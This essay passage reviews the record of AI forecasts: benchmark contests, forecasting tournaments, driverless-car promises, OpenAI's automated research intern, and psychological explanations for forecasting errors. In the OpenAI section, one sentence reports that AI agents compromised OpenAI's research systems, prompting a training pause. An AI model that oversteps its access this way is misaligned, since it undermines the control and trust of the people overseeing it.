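The first two results were outside the forecasters' 90 per cent confidence ranges. Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters had. Progress on the altered images, which test a program's robustness, was slower than forecast.

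The direction of the MATH error depended on a single day. Google's program Minerva raised the record from about 7 per cent to 50.3 per cent on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If the deadline had been 29 June, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too optimistic. The contest's forecast for 2025 is stronger evidence that forecasters underestimated progress. It was 52 per cent, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, but Minerva almost reached it three years early. By 2025 the best programs got about 97 per cent on a selection of 500 questions from the test.

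Forecasters did adjust. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored predictions for June 2023, including his own. The best MATH score was 69.6 per cent, slightly below his median forecast, and the best MMLU score was somewhat above his median for that benchmark. Both were well within the range he expected. Metaculus forecasters did about as well, but Hypermind forecasters again set their upper limit for MMLU far too low.

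### The mathematics olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest between June and October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others were "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of forecasting on general questions. They tried to persuade one another and then gave final probabilities. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

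Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probabilities people had assigned to what then happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

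The olympiad is the leading competition for school students, and its problems require full proofs. A year after the gold-medal result, several AI systems got perfect scores.

All four of these events happened, and the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. Under the superforecasters' probabilities, the combination therefore had at most a 2.3 per cent chance, and under the experts' it had at most 8.6 per cent. This is good evidence, though not proof, that both groups expected too little progress. The four events don't count as separate pieces of evidence, because the same improvements in language models raised all the scores.

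In the same contest, both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a formula that continued the existing trend.

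### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who expect advanced AI soon might be expected to overestimate test scores. At the turn of 2025, 421 people took part in a survey by the website AI Digest, and half of them thought that machines would do every task better than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the state of things at the end of the year:

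| Question | Latest figure when the survey opened or soon after | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
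| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on research tasks and mathematics, too low on cybersecurity and desktop tasks, and too high on software faults. Their worst financial forecast, for revenue, was too low, partly because the survey gave them an old starting figure. The real revenue rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. They expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting figure, so the old figure accounts for roughly two-fifths of the error. The rest of the error arose because the companies grew faster than even this group expected.

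Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in that survey, made ten forecasts for 2026 and scored them in mid-August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). She had given five easier tasks about an 80 per cent chance of being achieved by the end of the year, and five harder ones about 20 per cent. By mid-August, AI had done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest olympiad problem, and could probably do a third, producing a simple story game from a single paragraph of instructions. Among the harder tasks, AI had proved publishable mathematics, though it had perhaps not written the paper unaided.

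Cotra judged that AI was reaching these milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities imply about five successes over the year, or about three by mid-August at an even pace. Three or four had happened by then, depending on whether the mathematics paper counts, so this count suggests she underestimated progress only modestly, if at all. AI lagged in practical organisation. She was unsure whether it could arrange a child's birthday party from start to finish, and thought a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

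### Hinton and the radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

Hinton did not say which scans or radiologists he meant. In January 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their program had outperformed all six radiologists at reading mammograms in a test, so his forecast, read narrowly, came true on time. But radiologists read hundreds of kinds of scan, decide which ones a patient needs, and discuss the results with other doctors. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had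 been speaking only of image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

His advice is easier to judge than his forecast. A hospital system that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have been short of them both five and ten years later.

### Driverless cars

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept a list of 20 dated promises about driverless cars, mostly made by senior executives around 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he reports that 18 were due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018, and none had come true.

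Brooks chose the promises to illustrate hype, so they are not a fair sample. His verdict also depends on what counts as driverless. The executives of 2017 had promised cars that would manage without human help. By August 2025 Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had roughly 1,800 cars carrying paying passengers in five American cities with nobody at the wheel, but the cars can request help from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco that December, cars at dark traffic lights sent so many confirmation requests that the staff fell behind and the waiting cars blocked junctions.

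Some promises failed within weeks. In October 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company's taxi service in Austin would grow from about 30 cars to 500 by the end of the year. By November he was talking about only doubling the fleet. All these cars had a Tesla employee in the front to intervene. Waymo had promised to add two cities in 2025 and did so. Evidently, some companies can estimate their projects much more reliably than others working on the same problem at the same time.

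### A sceptic's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published his own dated predictions about cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many people thought the predictions were very pessimistic. Eight years later he concluded that they had held up well, but that he had been "a little too optimistic".

Brooks's method makes a good score easier to get. Most of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they fail only if it happens before then, and they count as correct even if it never happens. For example, he predicted that electric cars would make up 30 per cent of American car sales no earlier than 2027. Their share in 2025 was under 8.5 per cent. He counts the prediction as correct, although he admits it was probably "wildly optimistic".

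When Brooks predicted that something would happen by a certain date, he was too optimistic in the ordinary sense of expecting it too soon. He expected frequent tourist flights to the edge of space by 2026, and a talking assistant with a long-term memory in general use by 2025. In his view, neither happened. His verdict on the assistant is strict, since some chatbots could recall earlier conversations by then, but he wanted one that follows what is going on in a person's life.

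His clearest error in the other direction was to predict that no driverless taxi service would take passengers between arbitrary points in a major American city before 2032. By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that he said "looks and feels like this". He does not count it as a miss, because the service uses remote staff and its cars sometimes stop somewhere other than the requested place.

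In his 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks agreed to count services with remote staff when judging another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 large American cities before 2028. Waymo was aiming for only ten by the end of 2026, so the looser rule did not threaten that prediction. If he applied the same rule to the San Francisco prediction, he could defend it only by pointing to the stopping places.

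In 2025 Brooks also rechecked a prediction he had mocked in a 1988 magazine column, *AI: great expectations*. He had written that a Stanford professor predicted that by 1963 people would talk to computers in English instead of programming them. On rereading the professor's paper, he found it said only that people would teach a new kind of machine using "the language of men", and he admitted he had exaggerated. The same column listed mechanical stenographers and translators among the unjustified hopes of 1949, and both now exist.

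### Short timelines, missed and revised

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, but he did not say whose code. In early 2026 Google reported that AI was writing about half of its code, so the forecast was too early for the software industry as a whole, even if some teams at AI companies had reached 90 per cent.

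A month after Amodei's remark, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AI to take over AI research around 2030. The original forecast has not yet been shown wrong, because 2027 has not arrived. Cotra's scoring the following August suggests that progress then sped up again.

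Companies that sell AI sometimes underestimate it. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI forecast that AI would make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but ten months later AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Both are project estimates, like the speech plan of 1971. They are far bolder than anything in the 2016 survey, in which researchers thought it would take 80 to 124 years to automate their own occupation, depending on where they had studied.

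OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This test dates from at least March, when Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that the intern would handle tasks of that length. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, or how much help it may have.

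Most of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at list prices. The agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, since an agent can work all day on something that fails.

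The success rates are more informative. OpenAI had another AI system classify whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The success rate rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

The company's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reports that agents were completing 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, twice the share in March. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

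OpenAI probably met its goal on time if an intern is someone who can do a few days' work with regular supervision, but it had still not met the goal two months later if an intern must usually be able to finish a half-day task unsupervised. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the goal, and outsiders may find that judgment hard to check. METR, an independent tester, says in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the relevant abilities are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

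The deadline for OpenAI's March 2028 goal has not passed, and the company might miss it on purpose. In July 2026, after agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose safety rules. A delay for safety reasons would be weak evidence of how hard it is to automate research.

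### Are tests early and practical uses late?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that AI models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Mathematics and driverless cars fit this well, as does AI's success at the olympiad but not at planning a wedding.

Other results do not fit Patel's rule. Forecasters overestimated scores on two kinds of tests, those using altered images and those using software faults. They underestimated the revenue of AI companies by almost half, and spending of $30 billion a year suggests that customers find the products useful. Epoch AI itself treats revenue as a possible counterexample to the rule. The practical forecasts that predicted dates much too early were mainly about machines that move around in the physical world or take over a whole occupation.

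Forecasters' incentives also matter. The test forecasts came mostly from surveys and contests, where nobody's business depended on the answer, while many of the dates for driverless cars came from people who were selling cars or raising money. The closest to a fair comparison is the 2016 survey, in which one group of researchers answered questions about both kinds of task. They forecast automated truck driving for 2027, years later than most of the executives' dates for cars, and that forecast could still come true.

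## What explains the errors?

Most early forecasts about translation and conversation gave dates that were too early. But the 1971 speech plan was on time, and forecasters in the 2020s expected machines to take longer to master mathematics than they did. People have offered at least six explanations for such errors, and each fits some cases better than others. Several describe causes that would produce the same error, so a wrong date alone rarely shows why the forecaster got it wrong.

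### Late theses and the planning fallacy

The planning fallacy has the best experimental support. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses when they would hand them in. On average the students expected to take 33.9 days, but they took 55.5. Only 30 per cent finished by their best-estimate date, and fewer than half finished by the date they had given for everything going "as poorly as it possibly could". The averages leave out four students who had still not finished two semesters later.

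In a second study, the researchers told some students that they would check the forecasts for accuracy. Those students were just as optimistic as the rest, which suggests that the students were not giving hopeful dates just to impress the researchers. On average, students were 74 per cent sure that they would finish their academic tasks on time, but they did so only 37 per cent of the time.

A third study recorded what students said aloud while they estimated when they would finish a piece of work. About 71 per cent of their thoughts concerned how the work would go, 3 per cent concerned what might go wrong, and 1 per cent concerned problems with earlier work.

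The researchers then tested whether thinking about the past would help. They gave students one or two weeks to do a computer exercise that took about an hour:

| What students did before forecasting | Forecast | Actual time | On time | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 29% | 1.8 days |
| Recalled when they had finished similar work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 38% | 2.0 days |
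| Recalled it, then described how this exercise could go the same way | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 60% | 1.9 days |

Remembering earlier work made little difference to students' predictions unless they also connected it to the new exercise. When they did, their predictions were no longer too optimistic overall, but the average error stayed about the same because more students gave dates that were too late.

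In a fifth study, other students forecast when the first group would finish. These observers expected it to take 8.5 days, 1.7 days longer than it did. The planning fallacy is therefore no reason to expect outsiders' forecasts to be too early.

Minsky and Papert's promise of a circuit-repairing machine within three years fits this pattern, because they were forecasting their own laboratory's work. The people who would do the work also made the estimates for the 1971 speech plan and IBM's dictation project, and both were on time. These two successes do not refute a general tendency, since some of the thesis students also finished on time. Rein Turn of RAND's forecast is harder to explain this way, because he was not building a speech system but still expected affordable ones much too soon.

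The size of the errors is another problem. In the first two studies, students took about 1.6 to 1.8 times as long as they had expected. If Léon Dostert's five-year forecast for machine translation had been too short by the same factor, machine translation would have arrived in about 1963. That is close to when the first system entered regular use, but half a century too early for good everyday translation. The students already knew how to write a thesis, whereas nobody in 1954 knew how to make a machine choose the right meaning of a word. According to *Backward planning* (2016), people misjudge completion dates more than working time, partly because of interruptions and competing activities, which were not the main obstacles to machine translation.

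### Forecasting from similar projects

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is to start from the record of similar projects. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates this with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who once worked with a team on a new school curriculum in Israel. Its members estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40 per cent had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly worse than average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

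The expert had given an optimistic estimate himself, although he knew about the other teams. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman concedes that the expert's survey was informal, but it was still far more accurate than the team's plan. Flyvbjerg describes a more careful version of the method:

1. Choose a group of past projects that is large enough for statistics, but similar enough to the new one.
2. Find out how those projects went, including how widely the results varied.
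3. Compare the new project with that range to find its most likely result.

In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, Friesdorf (2020) tested the method on people's own projects. In three of four studies, people who used it made less optimistic forecasts. Just knowing that they tended to finish late did not have this effect.

The first step, finding comparable past projects, is difficult for AI. ARPA's study group had almost no earlier projects on connected speech to compare with its own. If it had used translation projects instead, it would probably have predicted failure, and would have been wrong. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that comparable projects are harder to find for a new technology.

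In 1965, Hubert Dreyfus informally compared game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and expected further disappointments. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the scientists behind the Dartmouth proposal should have been more reliable than Dreyfus "by all reasonable measures", but his predictions were better.

But past results can mislead people when conditions change. The observers in the 1994 study were too pessimistic partly because the students finished that exercise earlier than they said they usually did. Someone who based a forecast on AI's slow progress in mathematics before 2022 would also have been too pessimistic.

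### Success on the easiest problems

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel explained the confidence of the 1950s differently. In a 1960 passage that Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel wrote that many translation researchers had thought a working system was near because they had quickly solved a large number of problems. But these were "just the simplest ones", and the few that remained were very hard.

Suppose a team solves 80 of its 100 problems in the first year. At that rate, the other 20 should take three months. But if each one takes a year and the team has to solve them one at a time, it will need another 20 years.

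Dreyfus applied the argument to AI as a whole. If any movement towards a goal counts as progress, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards the moon. By 1982 *Fortune* magazine was calling this mistake the "first-step fallacy", according to Muehlhauser.

Chess was one of Dreyfus's examples. In 1958, before Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had finished debugging their chess program, Simon claimed that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would give machines the problem-solving power they still needed. In October 1960, the program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner.

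The argument fits the reaction to the 1954 demonstration well, and probably the hopes that followed SHRDLU. But knowing about the problem does not prevent it. Bar-Hillel collected failed predictions, including a 1957 claim that in about two years a machine would read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 he reported that the best estimates he knew of put a reliable machine for reading print five years away. Kay wrote in 1973 that such machines were still not good enough, so people had to type the text in.

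It is also hard to predict which early successes will lead to further progress. James Baker's Dragon program was slow and inaccurate, but it used the statistical method that later made dictation practical. Dreyfus classed the translation of ordinary language among the tasks he called "totally intractable" for digital computers. He was right that an early success proves little, but he treated the later difficulties as proof that the problem had no solution.

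### Tasks that seem easy to people

People may also misjudge a task because they do it without noticing how. The best-known statement of this idea is in the robotics researcher Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and draughts fairly easily, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving around. This is now called Moravec's paradox.

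In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay for AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes Moravec's explanation that evolution has had about a billion years to improve the parts of the brain that control the senses and movement, but perhaps less than 100,000 years to improve abstract thought. On this account, seeing and moving seem easy because people are so good at them, while reasoning seems hard only because people are bad at it.

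Speech fits the first half of this explanation, because listeners fill in unclear sounds without realising it. Forecasters who overlooked this would have expected speech recognisers too soon.

Unlike the planning fallacy, Moravec's paradox can account for errors in both directions. If it explains the errors, forecasts should be too early for things people do without effort, such as talking and driving, and too late for things people find hard, such as olympiad mathematics. That matches many of the cases. Chess is an exception, since people find it hard but Simon's forecast was thirty years too early.

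Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. His argument divides tasks into four kinds:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | noughts and crosses | playing football |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web | predicting share prices |

Researchers have little reason to discuss noughts and crosses, which is already solved, or predicting share prices, where they make almost no progress. If they discuss only tasks like football and web search, it will look as though whatever is easy for people is hard for machines.

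Narayanan also points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox, until it improved dramatically around 2012. He suggests that programs may do best where they can check many answers quickly and accurately. This explains the success in mathematics at least as well as the evolutionary explanation does, because computers can check formal proofs.

Epoch AI defends a narrower version of Moravec's claim, limited to abilities old enough for natural selection to have made them very efficient. Even this version does not clearly cover language, because hearing is ancient but speech is much more recent. There is good evidence that people overlook the work involved in understanding speech, but much weaker evidence that evolution determines how hard a task will be for a machine.

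### An easier goal in place of the real one

"Intelligence" and "understanding" are hard to test, so researchers often choose something they can measure instead. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck describe early AI researchers' belief that chess would reveal the core of human thought. These researchers expected to find general principles in the game and then apply them elsewhere. Anyone who accepted this would have expected general intelligence soon after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

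People sometimes replace the goal with a series of easier ones. Simon announced a program that would find "highly creative" combinations at the end of a chess game. Dreyfus complained that it considered only sequences in which every move gave check, which left far fewer moves to examine. Simon's article mentioned this restriction but did not emphasise it.

If people often confuse the measurable goal with the real one, more forecasts should come true on a narrow reading than on a broad one. Of the 13 main language forecasts made between 1950 and 1989, from Turing's to that of Makhoul and colleagues, six were on time if read narrowly, but only one, the RAND forecast of typewriters that take dictation, was on time if read broadly. These 13 are not a random sample, but the difference is large.

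This explains why Harpy could meet its targets and still disappoint people, but it doesn't account for the seven forecasts that were late even on the narrow reading, or for Simon's chess prediction, which was wrong by its own criterion.

Choosing a measurable goal could also make a forecast too late. A forecaster might predict a distant date for an olympiad medal because they assume a program needs broad intelligence to win one, when narrower abilities would be enough. This may have happened in the forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022, but their results do not show what the forecasters assumed.

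### Promises made for money

There is some direct evidence that researchers exaggerated to get funding. Kay's testimony about the promises of translation researchers is one example. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, similarly told *Fortune* in 1982 that when money for AI was scarce, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". But neither man identified a particular forecast as dishonest.

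Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, in which people deceive themselves, from strategic misrepresentation, in which they deliberately understate costs or overstate benefits to win approval. Both produce the same errors, so a wrong date alone cannot show which was responsible. He thinks deliberate misrepresentation explains more where people are competing hard for money, and optimism bias explains more where they are not.

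The thesis students were too optimistic even though they had no grant to win, so a financial motive can't explain every error. People seeking funding also don't always make bold promises. Minsky and Papert set no date in their 1970 funding proposal, and the 1971 speech group turned down ARPA's more ambitious request.

The early dates that car executives gave for driverless cars are some evidence for the incentive explanation. But many of the executives were forecasting their own companies' projects, so the planning fallacy would also explain those dates.

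Incentives can also encourage caution. Muehlhauser describes a 1984 panel at which senior AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared if expectations rose too high. The moderator, Drew McDermott, urged his colleagues to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". A researcher with that worry might prefer to forecast a date that is too late. This probably doesn't explain the errors in the forecasting contests, where people had more reason to be accurate than cautious.

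### Data and computing power

Forecasters can also misjudge what an ability needs or when those needs will be met. Their dates will be too early if they underestimate how much data a program needs, and too late if they underestimate how fast computers will improve.

Claude Shannon described the second mistake in 1963. He said that people tend to extend the past in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their forecasts are usually "far too conservative". Suppose computing power starts at 1 unit and doubles every two years. It rises by 1 unit in the first two years, and someone who expects the same rise every two years will predict 11 units after 20 years. The true figure will be 1,024.

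Shannon did not think faster computers would be enough. He noted that the largest simulated neural networks had a few thousand cells, while he estimated that the human brain had about ten billion. He wrote that even with enough parts, nobody would know how to connect them. He correctly expected few spectacular results from neural networks in the next decade or two.

Narayanan argues that researchers had established most of the ideas behind deep learning by the 1980s. Computer vision did not benefit from them until about 2012, partly because researchers had only recently begun using graphics processors for AI. A forecaster in the 1980s who recognised the right method but overlooked the computing power it needed could therefore have predicted success 25 years too early. A lack of data similarly delayed speech recognition.

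The study group of 1971 handled computing better than most, because it specified how fast a machine its system would need.

Flyvbjerg offers a way to test whether forecasting errors come from poor information. If they do, forecasts should miss in both directions, and the errors should shrink as forecasters learn. But railways cost on average 45 per cent more than planners forecast, and cost forecasts for transport projects had not improved in 70 years, so Flyvbjerg blames bias.

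The early language forecasts also mostly erred in one direction, which suggests bias, while the errors since 2016 have gone both ways. But this test for bias is less reliable for AI than for railways, because many AI forecasters relied on the same assumptions about data and computers. One wrong assumption could have shifted all their dates in the same direction, even without wishful thinking.

### Comparing the explanations

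In the table, "supported" means that there is some evidence for the explanation besides the wrong date. "Possible" means that the explanation would produce the error, but there is no other evidence for it. "No" means that the explanation would not produce the error.

| Explanation | Translation, 1954: too early | Chess, 1957: too early | Speech plan, 1971: on time | Circuit repair, 1973: too early | Mathematics, 2021–22: too late |
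|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | possible | possible | no | possible | no |
| First success | supported | supported | no | possible | no |
| Hidden difficulty | supported | no | the group allowed for it | possible | possible |
| Easier goal | no | no | explains the disappointment | no | possible |
| Incentives | possible | possible | no | possible | no |
| Data and computing | supported | possible | the group allowed for it | possible | possible |

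The planning fallacy and the first-success argument explain only forecasts that were too early, while misjudged difficulty and misjudged inputs can also explain forecasts that were too late. An easier goal or a fear of embarrassment could also make a forecast too late, but there is little evidence that either has.

The explanations can be hard to separate, as with the estimate for the circuit-repairing machine. Minsky and Papert were estimating their own project soon after SHRDLU's success, and the estimate was part of a request for money. The machine also had to see and to understand ordinary English, which people do without effort. A private letter from 1973 with a later date would be evidence that they exaggerated, while one with the same date would suggest that they believed what they told ARPA.

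The mathematics forecasters may have overestimated how hard the problems were for machines, or underestimated how much computing power and data the programs would receive. Their published probabilities are consistent with either mistake. To tell the two apart, the organizers of the forecasting contests would also have had to ask them how much computing the best program would use.
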